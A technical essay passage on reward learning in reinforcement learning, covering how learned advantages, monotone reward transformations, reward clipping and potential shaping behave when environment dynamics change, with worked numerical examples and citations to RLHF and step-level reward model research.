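How much this matters depends on how much worse the old policy is than the new best one. If the bridge fails with probability p, it is worth 9 − 29p, which stays above 7 until p reaches about 7%. Below that, the stored advantage still gives the right answer. In general, an agent that reuses the exact advantage does as well as one that copies the old policy. Successor redistribution can do more damage, since it can make an agent abandon a policy that was still good. But anyone who learns a reward to transfer it hopes to do better than copying the old policy, and reusing the advantage can't achieve that.

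Advantages are also attractive as rewards because they make planning trivial. In 1999, Ng and colleagues recommended using the optimal value function as a potential, which gives a shaped reward that averages to A* under the training dynamics. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues use the same form to solve decision problems in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024). They call a problem "normal" when the optimal policy is worth zero in every state, and their algorithm adjusts the rewards until the problem is close to normal. To raise a state's value, it changes the reward of every action that can lead there, in proportion to the probability of arriving. The final rewards incorporate both the result of the planning and the transition probabilities used in it, which is convenient for solving that one problem.

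### How preferences can teach an advantage

Few people would store 0 and −2 on purpose if they knew the bridge might change. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard method, learning rewards from people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour, produces such numbers anyway. Most algorithms for this method assume that people compare segments like the fallible judge of the previous section, by their partial returns, the sums of reward within each segment.

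The alternative is that people compare regret, meaning how far the decisions in each segment fell short of the best available ones. The regret of one step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which is −A*(s,a), so advantages take the place of rewards. With β = 1, the probability of preferring segment σ₁ to σ₂ becomes

logistic(Σ A* over σ₁ − Σ A* over σ₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two segments of equal length in a task that costs 1 per step. Both have a partial return of −2, but the first consists of optimal moves and has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4. Under the partial-return model, people would be indifferent between them, but most readers will probably prefer the first. In an earlier paper, from 2022, the same group found that the regret model explained a set of human preferences better and needed fewer preferences to learn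 from.

The two models are otherwise the same. Under both, the algorithm searches for a function of single steps whose sums explain the choices. If people compare regret, it finds A* or an approximation, which an engineer who assumed partial returns would misinterpret as a reward. People who compare regret also judge decisions rather than outcomes, so their preferences cannot reveal successor redistribution.

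Which preference model fits may depend partly on how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments on steering people towards one model or the other, including by training them and by changing the question. Preferences closer to partial returns would be more useful to someone who wants a reward they can reuse.

### Errors in a learned advantage

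Mistaking the exact advantage for a reward does no harm in the training environment. The optimal policies are the same, and planning is unnecessary because picking the action with the highest advantage is already optimal. A learned advantage contains errors, though, and Knox and colleagues studied their effects in small gridworlds, using artificial preferences generated by the regret model. They compared an agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage with one that treats the learned advantages as rewards and plans.

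The two agents can differ only if the highest score in some state is not zero. When the researchers shifted the scores so that the highest one in every state was exactly zero, the agents performed identically in all 90 gridworlds. Preferences alone don't make the highest score zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the comparison between two segments of equal length. The constant doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest score, but it can determine whether a planning agent finishes its task. If scores are slightly above zero, the planning agent can collect reward forever by walking in circles, whereas if they are slightly below zero, every extra step reduces its total reward, so it does best to stop as soon as it can.

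From this, Knox and colleagues predicted that the planning agent's behaviour depends on the loop, a path that ends where it began, with the highest total score. The agent will never finish if that total is positive and will always finish if it is negative. Whether it does better or worse than an agent that picks the highest score therefore depends on whether finishing is better under the true reward. They tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 gridworlds of at most ten cells, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and preferences with and without noise. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

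A partial remedy is to add steps in which nothing happens to segments that reach the end of the task, giving the scores a fixed point at zero. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues write that the remedy matters for planning with the scores and barely affects picking the action with the highest score, but they report the significance tests the other way round in one figure caption. They warn that even with the remedy, the learned scores often contain an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task.

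In 100 gridworlds, an agent that learned by trial and error reached good behaviour faster with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, because it got immediate feedback on how good each decision was. An engineer who checked only the training environment would think the reward was excellent, which may help explain why the mistake of using the advantage as a reward has gone unnoticed.

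All these experiments evaluate the policy in the environment that the preferences came from, so they show that the mistake is often harmless under fixed dynamics but don't test transfer. An agent with the exact advantage ignores new dynamics. If the advantage is slightly wrong, however, new transitions can create a loop with a positive total score, and the agent may abandon the old policy to go round that loop.

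### What the scores of a chat assistant mean

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences uses the same mathematics. The developers of systems such as ChatGPT collected comparisons between responses, fitted a scoring model to them with the partial-return formula, and trained the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. In a conversation, a response is an action, and the user's next message is part of the transition to a new state.

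Knox and colleagues find the usual account of this procedure odd. A reward is supposed to accumulate over the whole conversation, but the training treats each response as if nothing came after it, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The data can't justify this choice because, with segments of a single response, the fitted scores are the same whatever γ is, although the best policy for a given reward usually depends on γ. If the scores are instead interpreted as advantages, they already include the later consequences of each response, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct and γ has no role. The developers could adopt this interpretation without changing their code.

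Whether the score is a reward or an advantage matters, however, when it is reused under different dynamics. Suppose people prefer an assistant that asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, because they expect the user to answer and the next response to be better. If the score is an advantage, it includes the value of that expected answer. Now suppose the same scoring model is used to train an assistant that processes requests overnight, when nobody is there to reply. The question uses up the assistant's only turn and achieves nothing, but its score is as high as before. A true reward would give the question little or nothing and reward the good response that follows it, so planning under the new dynamics would drop the question.

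Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation under changed dynamics as a reason to learn a true reward for conversations. One way to learn it is to use the regret model and search for the reward whose optimal advantage explains the preferences. But the optimal advantage changes whenever the candidate reward does, so the algorithm must approximate it again at every training step. They had a method for doing this in small gridworlds and regarded doing it for language models as an open research problem.

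### Step-level reward models for agents

Some researchers now use advantages as rewards deliberately. A process reward model scores every step of a task instead of only the final result, which makes it easier for a language model to learn which steps helped. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy μ, optimal or not, is an ideal reward for this purpose. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π in a task with a fixed number of steps and no discount. The expected sum of μ's advantages along π's path is

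J(π) − J(μ).

Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the advantages rank all policies as the true reward does. Using Q-values as the reward instead can fail, because they count the same future reward again at each step. For example, suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another starts a three-step path that ends in a reward of 0.9. With Q-values as the reward, the slower option earns 0.9 three times, for a total of 2.7, so it looks better than the quick one.

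The identity holds only for the transition model used to compute the advantages. In the bridge example, the bridge's advantage is 2 higher than the road's under every policy, so reusing any of these advantage functions after the transitions change loses the same 12.5.

Whether this is a practical problem depends on the task. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) trains models to predict the advantage of each step in a language model's reasoning, measured under a separate "prover" policy, and adds the prediction to the reward for a correct final answer. When a model writes out a solution to a math problem, the immediate effect of a step is always to add that step to the text. But when an agent calls software tools, the tools' replies are part of the dynamics, and an update to a tool can change those replies.

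In one case from *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the best action depends on how a tool works. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The copy command in that environment works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first, and copying straight away with full file paths is a mistake. If the command accepted paths, copying straight away would be the quicker solution, but a step-level score learned with the original command would still penalise it.

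No work from 2025 or 2026 discussed here tests for this directly, by changing only the transition dynamics and training a new policy with the same preference-trained or step-level reward model. The nearest experiments change the whole task. Li and colleagues built 984 test cases from four collections of tool-using tasks. Each case has a correct and an incorrect next action, and they measured how often a reward model picks the correct one. Four models trained to judge mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

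They also trained three reward models on two of the four collections and tested them on the other two, where the starting language model was right about 65% of the time. Training it to predict the labels lowered its accuracy there to about 52%, or to about 56% when it also learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices raised accuracy to 79%. So the training method seems to matter at least as much as the distance between the tasks. When the researchers had various models choose the best of eight attempts by an agent, models that were more accurate on these cases generally improved the agent's results more, and models below 50% accuracy often made them worse.

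It's hard to tell how much of this concerns dynamics, since the collections differ in their tools, their requests and the errors they contain. These reward models also receive a description of the available tools. A model that uses this description could lower an action's score when the tool changes, which would make it more than a stored table of advantages. The rewards of 0 and −2 in the bridge example can't adjust in this way. Testing the same request with two versions of a tool would show whether the models adjust their scores.

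Other results are similarly mixed. *AgentRM* (2025), which covers nine tasks including web navigation, text games and tool use, found that fine-tuning a reward model on a single task mostly improved an agent's results on unseen tasks, whereas fine-tuning the agent directly generalised poorly. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), one learned reward for a robot arm became meaningless in a new scene that its training had not covered, while a reward based on a learned model of the world still worked. After training with a pepper, only the policy trained on the world-model reward could put a piece of garlic on a plate. This test changed the object and scene more than the effects of the robot's actions.

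Two related problems are easy to confuse with changed dynamics. *FLoRA* (2025) adapts a reward model to new human preferences without erasing what it had learned. The true reward changes in that setting, so the old one would be out of date even if every action still had the same consequences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the errors that arise when the learner's model of an environment is slightly wrong, rather than when the learner moves to a different environment.

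Other developers avoid reusing a fixed reward. *RLAnything* (2026) keeps training the reward model together with the agent while adapting the tasks, which improved the reward model's accuracy on both single steps and final outcomes. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do no reward training and instead ask a general-purpose model one yes/no question about each step, using the probability of its answer as a score. The same model works for household tasks and web shopping, with a different question for each. If a tool or a user changes, an engineer can rewrite the question, but someone first has to notice that the old one no longer identifies the useful steps.

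## Monotone transformations of the reward

The tests of step-level reward models described above measure only whether a model scores a correct action higher than an incorrect one. A reward can pass such a test every time and still be wrong about how much better the correct action is. Zero-preserving monotone transformations produce errors of this kind. Skalse and colleagues define them by two conditions on single transitions. Writing x for a transition (s,a,s'), a reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if, for all x and x',

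R₁(x) ≤ R₁(x') exactly when R₂(x) ≤ R₂(x'), and R₁(x) = 0 exactly when R₂(x) = 0.

Taking the square root of non-negative rewards satisfies both conditions. So does changing the ditch's reward from −10 to −1 in the delivery example, because sliding into the ditch is still the only step with a negative reward.

Monotone transformations do not preserve optimal policies in general. Their definition does not depend on τ, so an action that is optimal under the transformed reward can be suboptimal under the original, even in the training environment. The optimal policy is guaranteed to be preserved only when the dynamics make every choice a comparison between single rewards.

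### When a ranking is enough

Suppose an agent chooses between several doors. Each door always leads to the same room, and each room gives one reward after the same number of steps. The best door is the one with the largest reward, so any transformation that preserves the ranking of rewards preserves the best door. If the agent can also walk away and get nothing, the best choice also depends on which rewards are below zero, which is why the definition requires the transformation to map zero to zero.

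Discounting makes the timing of rewards matter. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 12 one step later is worth 10.8, so it beats a reward of 10 now. If we take square roots of the rewards, the later one is worth 3.12 and the immediate one 3.16, so the agent takes the immediate one. Adding a corridor in front of one room could therefore make the optimal policy under the transformed reward differ from the original, even though transitions are deterministic and each path still has one reward.

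van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, exploit this link between size and delay. People and animals often seem to discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward R after t steps is worth R/(1 + kt). The paper gives a transformation that makes an ordinary exponential discounter choose between an immediate reward r and a later reward R exactly as a hyperbolic discounter would, if each episode has a single reward at its end:

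g(R) = r e^(η(R/r − 1)), with η = −(log γ)/k.

With γ = 0.9, k = 0.1, r = 10 and g(0) = 0, both agents are indifferent between 10 now and 15 in five steps. If the later reward is instead 30 but arrives only half the time, the hyperbolic discounter is still indifferent, since 0.5 × 30/1.5 = 10, while the exponential discounter with the transformed reward values the gamble at about 24. An observer who saw only choices between immediate and delayed certain rewards could not tell the two agents apart.

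### Chance

If an agent chooses between guaranteed rewards of 4 and 9, taking square roots turns them into 2 and 3, and the agent still chooses the 9. If the 9 arrives only half the time, and the agent otherwise gets nothing, its expected value is 4.5, which is still more than 4. After the square root, the expected values are 1.5 and 2, so the agent takes the 4. Under the original reward, the 9 is the better choice when its probability is above about 44%, but under the square root the agent chooses it only above about 67%. Squaring the rewards has the opposite effect and makes the agent gamble on the 9 at any probability above about 20%.

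The delivery robot has the same problem. With the ditch's reward set to −1, the icy street is worth 7.8 and the tunnel is still the better route at 9. Gritting the street raises its apparent value to 9.12, so the robot switches from the tunnel to the street, even though the street's true value is 8.4.

This can happen even when the true value of every action stays the same. In an example from van Hasselt and colleagues, one action leads to a state worth 1. A second action leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. Its average value is therefore 2 for every p. Suppose the agent compresses the value v of the next state to √(v + 1) − 1. At p = 0.5, the second action averages 0.62 and the first 0.41, so the agent correctly chooses the second. At p = 0.1, the second action's average falls to 0.36, so the agent chooses the first.

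Decision theorists have known since the 1940s that choices under risk depend on more than how a person ranks the outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, those choices determine a utility function up to positive affine changes, which multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant. In the gamble above, for example, a person is indifferent between a certain 4 and a chance p of 9 at p = 4/9 if the utilities are 4 and 9, but at p = 2/3 if they are 2 and 3.

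Skalse and colleagues apply this theorem to whole runs of an environment, with the return as the utility. Choices between gambles over runs determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to the rewards of transitions that never occur. The theorem allows adding a constant to the return of a whole run, but adding a positive constant to every reward would favour longer runs.

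### Accumulation

Even under deterministic dynamics, a monotone transformation can change the optimal policy if paths can contain several rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single reward of 10 is worth more than two consecutive rewards of 1, which are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 together. If we clip all rewards to at most 1, the single reward is worth only 1, so the pair becomes the better choice. Clipping falls outside the definition because it merges different rewards, but a transformation that turns 10 into 1.5 and leaves 1 unchanged satisfies the definition and also makes the pair better.

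Such a reward can look perfect in training. If every training path contains either one 10 or one 1, an agent using the stored values of 1.5 and 1 always chooses correctly. In a new environment where it can collect the 1 twice, the agent does so instead of taking the 10, and gives up 8.1 in true return.

### What error-free comparisons reveal

Even error-free comparisons of behaviour can yield a reward function that ranks transitions correctly but gives them rewards of the wrong size. Suppose a judge sees pairs of fragments, which are stretches of behaviour of any length, and always reports correctly which has the higher return or that they tie. Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on what unlimited answers reveal about the reward. First, multiplying the reward by a positive constant or altering the reward of an impossible transition never changes an answer. Second, impossible transitions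 aside, any change that leaves every answer the same must be a zero-preserving monotone transformation. The second bound holds because a fragment can be a single step. Comparing two steps reveals which has the larger reward, and comparing a step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, reveals whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

Where an environment falls between the bounds depends on the fragments it can produce. In one example, there is a single state with two actions that both lead back to it. Action a₁ gives 1 and a₂ gives 1 + γ, so taking a₁ twice ties with taking a₂ once. Any reward that fits this tie must satisfy

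R(a₂) = (1 + γ)R(a₁),

and the only transformation that preserves this relation is positive scaling. (The printed proof has the two actions the wrong way round in this equation.)

For the other bound, Skalse and colleagues use two states. Moving from the first to the second gives a positive reward and every later step gives zero, so the size of the reward never affects a comparison. But with only one non-zero reward, any change made by a monotone transformation could also be made by scaling. Adding a second action allows changes that scaling can't make. If the two actions give rewards of 4 and 9, the judge would give the same answers if the rewards were 2 and 3, or 1 and 1,000.

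Comparing longer fragments can narrow down the possible transformations. If the agent could collect the reward of 4 twice in a row, the judge would compare 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 with 9 and choose the 9. If the rewards were replaced by their square roots, 2 and 3, the judge would compare 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 with 3 and choose the pair instead. This comparison therefore rules out the square root.

Comparisons reveal less about the reward when outcomes are random, because the judge compares outcomes rather than the gambles that led to them. If one action yields 4 for certain and another yields 9 half the time and otherwise nothing, the judge ranks 9 above 4 and 4 above nothing. Rewards of 4 and 9 fit this ranking, as do rewards of 2 and 3, but the gamble is optimal under the first pair and the certain outcome is optimal under the second. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they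 study suffice for computing an optimal policy in the training environment, but error-free comparisons do not when outcomes are random, even if the dynamics stay the same.

### Why mistakes help

A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the rewards. If a judge sometimes errs, following the logistic formula given earlier, the frequencies of the judge's preferences also determine the size of every possible reward. With β = 1, such a judge prefers a reward of 9 to one of 4 about 99.3% of the time, but a reward of 3 to one of 2 only 73% of the time.

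This result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge answered wrongly 10% of the time regardless of the size of the difference, the answers would reveal only the order. The result also requires a lot of data, since only about one answer in 150 would favour the 4 over the 9.

A small error in the noise model can produce a monotone transformation. Suppose the judge compares single steps with an empty fragment, and the probability of preferring the step follows the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Steps with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 then win 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.87% of the time. A learner that assumes the logistic formula infers rewards of 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. The order is right and zero is still zero, but larger rewards are inflated by larger factors. A 60% chance of the 3 looks better than a certain 2, by 3.96 to 3.76, although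 it is worth only 1.8. Comparing the steps with each other would expose the error, because the inferred rewards predict that the 3 beats the 2 about 94% of the time, while the actual rate would be 84%.

Nobody knows the right noise model for real people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the usual loss function for learning from preferences is under-specified without a preference model. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differs observably from data generated by the standard models of behaviour, and that most work assumes people are risk-neutral when they often are not. A person who values money as such but dislikes risk might choose a guaranteed 4 over a 50% chance of 9. A learner that assumes risk neutrality would have to explain this choice by assigning the 9 a lower value.

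### Reward clipping in Atari games

Developers have also transformed rewards on purpose to make learning easier. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, to play many Atari games with the same settings. Scores vary widely between games, so they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, observed that this changes the objective. Most non-zero rewards in these games are at least 1 in size, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores and not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as a pellet. The researchers replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which shifts and rescales the network's learning targets while keeping its predictions in the original units unchanged. The agent then learned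 to hunt ghosts and scored more.

Across 57 games, though, the true rewards helped less than one might expect. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 games. The median difference in human-normalised scores was only 0.4%, while the mean was 34%. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which brings many points. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute this partly to the discount of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

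*Return-based Scaling* (2021) also attributes clipping's success to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit collecting many rewards regardless of their size. That success is therefore no reason to expect clipping to work in other environments. Later agents could do without clipping. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent that used Pop-Art and played all 57 games reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. A baseline without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipping and nearly 0% without it.

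### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, left the rewards alone and compressed the Q-values. Their transformed Bellman operator moves each estimate towards

E[h(R(s,a) + γ max h⁻¹(Q(S',a')))], with the maximum over a',

where h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z. The inverse h⁻¹ returns the next state's value to its original units before the agent adds the reward, so accumulation causes no trouble. Two rewards of 1 get the value h(1.9) and a single 10 gets h(10), which is larger.

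Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the estimates converge to h(Q*) for any strictly increasing h, and h(Q*) has the same best actions as Q*. For random environments, they prove this convergence only when h multiplies by a positive constant. The operator averages values after compressing them, which can change the best action. A certain 4 becomes 1.28, while a 50% chance of 9 becomes 2.25/2 = 1.13, so the agent takes the 4 even though the other option averages 4.5.

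When outcomes are random, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) guarantees convergence for its choice of h only at discounts below about 0.02, and the limit may not be h(Q*). Its agent used a discount of 0.999 but still beat an average human in 40 of 42 games. In a six-game test, removing the transformation made the agent significantly worse. The gap in the theory may have done little harm because the Atari emulator is deterministic. *Agent57* (2020) adopted the same transformed Bellman operator, and *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards.

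The agent can avoid this error by averaging outcomes before compressing them. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, store values as logarithms, and averaging the logarithms of random outcomes gives too low a result. They therefore use two step sizes. The first is used to average new outcomes into the old estimate in the original units, and the second to move the stored logarithm towards the logarithm of that average. They prove that this method converges to the transformed Q* even when the environment is random.

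A similar choice arises in agents that learn a world model and plan with it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the symlog function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), to compress large numbers. A network trained with squared error on symlog values learns their average. Because rewards and returns may be random, the agent instead predicts probabilities for a range of possible values and averages those values in the original units. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) also predicts probabilities over a range of values for rewards and state values. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) returned to squared error on symlog values for its value estimates and found it robust across reward scales, although random returns should bias such estimates.

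The table shows these methods applied to the choice between a guaranteed reward of 4 and a 50% chance of 9. All values except those for clipping are in the original units.

| Method | Certain 4 | 9 half the time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 4.5 | gamble |
| Clipping to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | certain 4 |
| Transformed Bellman operator | 4 | 3.4 | certain 4 |
| Squared error on symlog values | 4 | 2.2 | certain 4 |
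| Averaging in the original units | 4 | 4.5 | gamble |

Compressing values is also less risky for transfer than clipping rewards, because the agent can still learn new values from the original rewards if the dynamics change. Clipping removes information about the size of rewards that can't be recovered.

### Learned rewards for language models

When developers fine-tune a language model, the reward model usually scores one complete response, and nothing random follows. A monotone transformation of the scores then keeps the best response to each prompt. But the usual objective also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, so the optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses. Each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(u/λ), where u is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty. The optimal policy therefore depends on the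 sizes of the scores, even with no random transitions and no rewards to sum over time.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference response 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, the raw scores from the logistic formula raise the second response's probability tenfold relative to the first, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Wang and colleagues subtract the reference response's score and take the logarithm of the logistic function of the result, which reduces the factor to 1.01.

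Their transformation also changes the result of adding scores for different qualities. For example, one response might beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw sums are equal, but the transformed sums favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed scores gave better results at every strength of the penalty, as judged by a separate model. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) borrows its transformations from economists' utility functions. Both methods aim to change the policy, and their success is evidence that monotone transformations can do so.

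*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a correct ranking is still sufficient for the trained policy to improve on the starting model, because training shifts probability towards better responses. The trained policy may not be the best one available under the penalty.

*InfAlign* (2024) removes the dependence on the magnitudes of the learned scores by replacing each score with its rank among the starting model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves these ranks unchanged. But the gaps between ranks depend on how often the starting model produces each response, so a different starting model would give different gaps.

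Rankings are also not enough to choose between whole models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm that sees only which of two responses people prefer can always select the best available model, because the data do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Averaging over prompts has the same effect as chance. If one model's answers are always worth 4 and another's are worth 9 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, choosing between them is the same problem as the earlier gamble. A different mix of prompts can change which model is better. The paper recommends asking people how much better one response is than the other.

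Pooling many people's answers hides how strongly they prefer one response to another, even if each person follows the logistic formula exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that choice frequencies cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average value, even for one prompt and two responses, unless the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in value. Suppose 60% of all answers favour response A over response B. Everyone might value A more by 0.4. Or 80% of people might value A more by 1.1 while the other 20% value it less by 10, which makes B better on average by about 1.1. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers would give A the higher score in both cases.

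## Which transformations survive every change of dynamics

Positive scaling and potential shaping preserve optimal policies under any change of dynamics, provided the shaping term uses the new environment's discount. Successor redistribution, optimality-preserving transformations and monotone transformations can change which policies are optimal once the dynamics change. Whether any other transformation preserves optimal policies under all dynamics depends on whether it must do so for every reward or only for a particular one.

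### The necessity theorem

Suppose an engineer adds a term F(s,a,s') to a reward R. If F is potential shaping, adding it preserves the optimal policies for all dynamics τ and all rewards R. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces this result to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, the necessity theorem, by which any F that is not potential shaping makes a suboptimal policy optimal for some dynamics τ and some reward R. Such an F may still preserve the optimal policies in a given environment, but an engineer who knows neither τ nor R can't be sure that it will.

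The proof constructs a counterexample from F. If F gives two actions different values for the same transition from s to s', we can choose dynamics in which both actions always lead from s to s'. The actions then differ only in their immediate reward. If the true reward slightly favors the action with the lower F value, adding F can make the other action optimal instead.

Otherwise F depends only on s and s'. Take a state s₃ that the agent never leaves, and subtract a constant from F so that staying there earns nothing. (Subtracting a constant is itself potential shaping when episodes never end.) Then compare the extra reward on a two-step route from s₁ to s₃ with the extra reward on the direct one:

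Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃) − F(s₁,s₃).

If Δ is zero for every s₁ and s₂, then F is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −F(s,s₃). So if F is not potential shaping, Δ is non-zero somewhere. Let the agent choose between the two routes there, with a true reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under R, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under R + F. If Δ is negative, the detour is better under R and the direct route is better under R + F. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives this construction and shows that the theorem also holds for the equilibria of multiplayer games.

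The delivery robot shows how such a term can go unnoticed. A bonus of 2 for driving from the depot into the yard raises the tunnel's value from 9 to 11. The tunnel was already the best route, so the optimal route doesn't change, but Δ is 2. If the street becomes perfectly safe, it is worth 10, which is more than the tunnel's true value of 9 but less than the 11 it has with the bonus, so the robot still takes the tunnel. A shaping term would have subtracted the bonus when the robot left the yard.

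*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a safe term can add reward around a loop. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every non-terminal state, each step between those states adds a reward of 1, even in a loop. An agent still gains nothing by looping, because every path collects a discounted total of 10. If the path reaches a terminal state, where the potential is zero, the last step adds 10, which equals the total, discounted from that step, that the agent would have collected by continuing forever.

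### When the dynamics are partly known

Ng and colleagues allowed any state to lead to any other, but we may know that some transitions are impossible. For example, someone training a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are but does know that the robot can't teleport. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that potential shaping is still the only safe term in many cases where some transitions are ruled out. They start from a list of transitions that might be possible and require F to be harmless for every reward and all dynamics that use only those transitions. Their one condition is that whenever a state can lead to two different successors, the list contains two different actions that could lead to them separately.

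Their proof is shorter than the original construction. Let the true reward be zero, so that every policy is optimal. A harmless F must leave every policy optimal, which means that all paths from the same state must collect the same discounted total of F. (For any two paths, one can choose deterministic dynamics that make both available.) Define Φ(s) as minus that total. The total from s is F(s,s') plus γ times the total from s', and rearranging gives

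F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The argument also shows that if a term preserves the best policies for every reward, it adds the same amount to every policy's return and so preserves the whole policy order. For a single reward, preserving the best policies is much easier than preserving the order, as the earlier sections showed.

The condition on actions excludes some environments. Suppose each episode begins with a coin toss that the agent can't influence, and both results lead to the same state. A bonus for heads doesn't affect any decision, but it is not potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues leave open how far their condition can be weakened.

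They also give a simple check for potential shaping. Any two two-step routes with the same start and end must collect the same discounted extra reward. The bicycle's bonus of 3 for every move towards its goal fails this check. With γ = 0.9, going forward and then back collects 3, while going back and then forward collects 2.7.

### Agreement on every gamble over paths

The necessity theorem concerns terms added to an unknown reward. Someone who has learned a reward has a different question: are these two rewards, the learned one and the true one, interchangeable everywhere? Skalse and Abate define a demanding version of this. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns of a path under R₁ and R₂. The two rewards are equivalent if, for every state s and every pair of probability distributions D₁ and D₂ over paths that start in s,

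E[G₁] under D₁ ≥ E[G₁] under D₂ exactly when E[G₂] under D₁ ≥ E[G₂] under D₂.

The distributions may include paths that are impossible in training, and no policy needs to be able to produce them. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling.

The main step resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument about utility. Suppose the worst path from s returns 0 under R₁ and the best returns 10. A path that returns 6 is then as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best path and a 40% chance of the worst. The path and the gamble must also be equally good under R₂, so the path's return under R₂ lies 60% of the way from the worst path's to the best path's. Since this holds for every path, G₂ = cG₁ + b for some positive c and some b. The constant c corresponds to scaling, and b, which may differ between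 starting states, corresponds to shaping.

Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences between distributions over paths only when the paths start in the same state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that if two distributions have different starting states, some potential reverses the preference between them. For example, suppose the delivery robot's expected return is 10 from the yard and 9 from the depot. A potential of 5 at the yard lowers the yard's return to 5, below the depot's 9. This reversal doesn't matter as long as the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

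### Two rewards that agree under every τ

Skalse and Abate show that this equivalence is not the same as agreeing on the policy order under every τ. In their example, there is a reward only when action a₁ is taken in state s₁ and leads to s₁ or s₂.

| Transition | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ leads from s₁ back to s₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| a₁ leads from s₁ to s₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every other transition | 0 | 0 |

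Let p and q be the probabilities of the two rewarded outcomes. Each use of a₁ in s₁ earns p + 0.5q on average under R₁ and 0.5p + q under R₂. A policy's expected return is that average times the expected discounted number of times it uses a₁ in s₁. The two averages are either both positive or both zero. If they are positive, both rewards rank policies by this discounted count, and if they are zero, all policies tie. So R₁ and R₂ order policies the same way under any dynamics.

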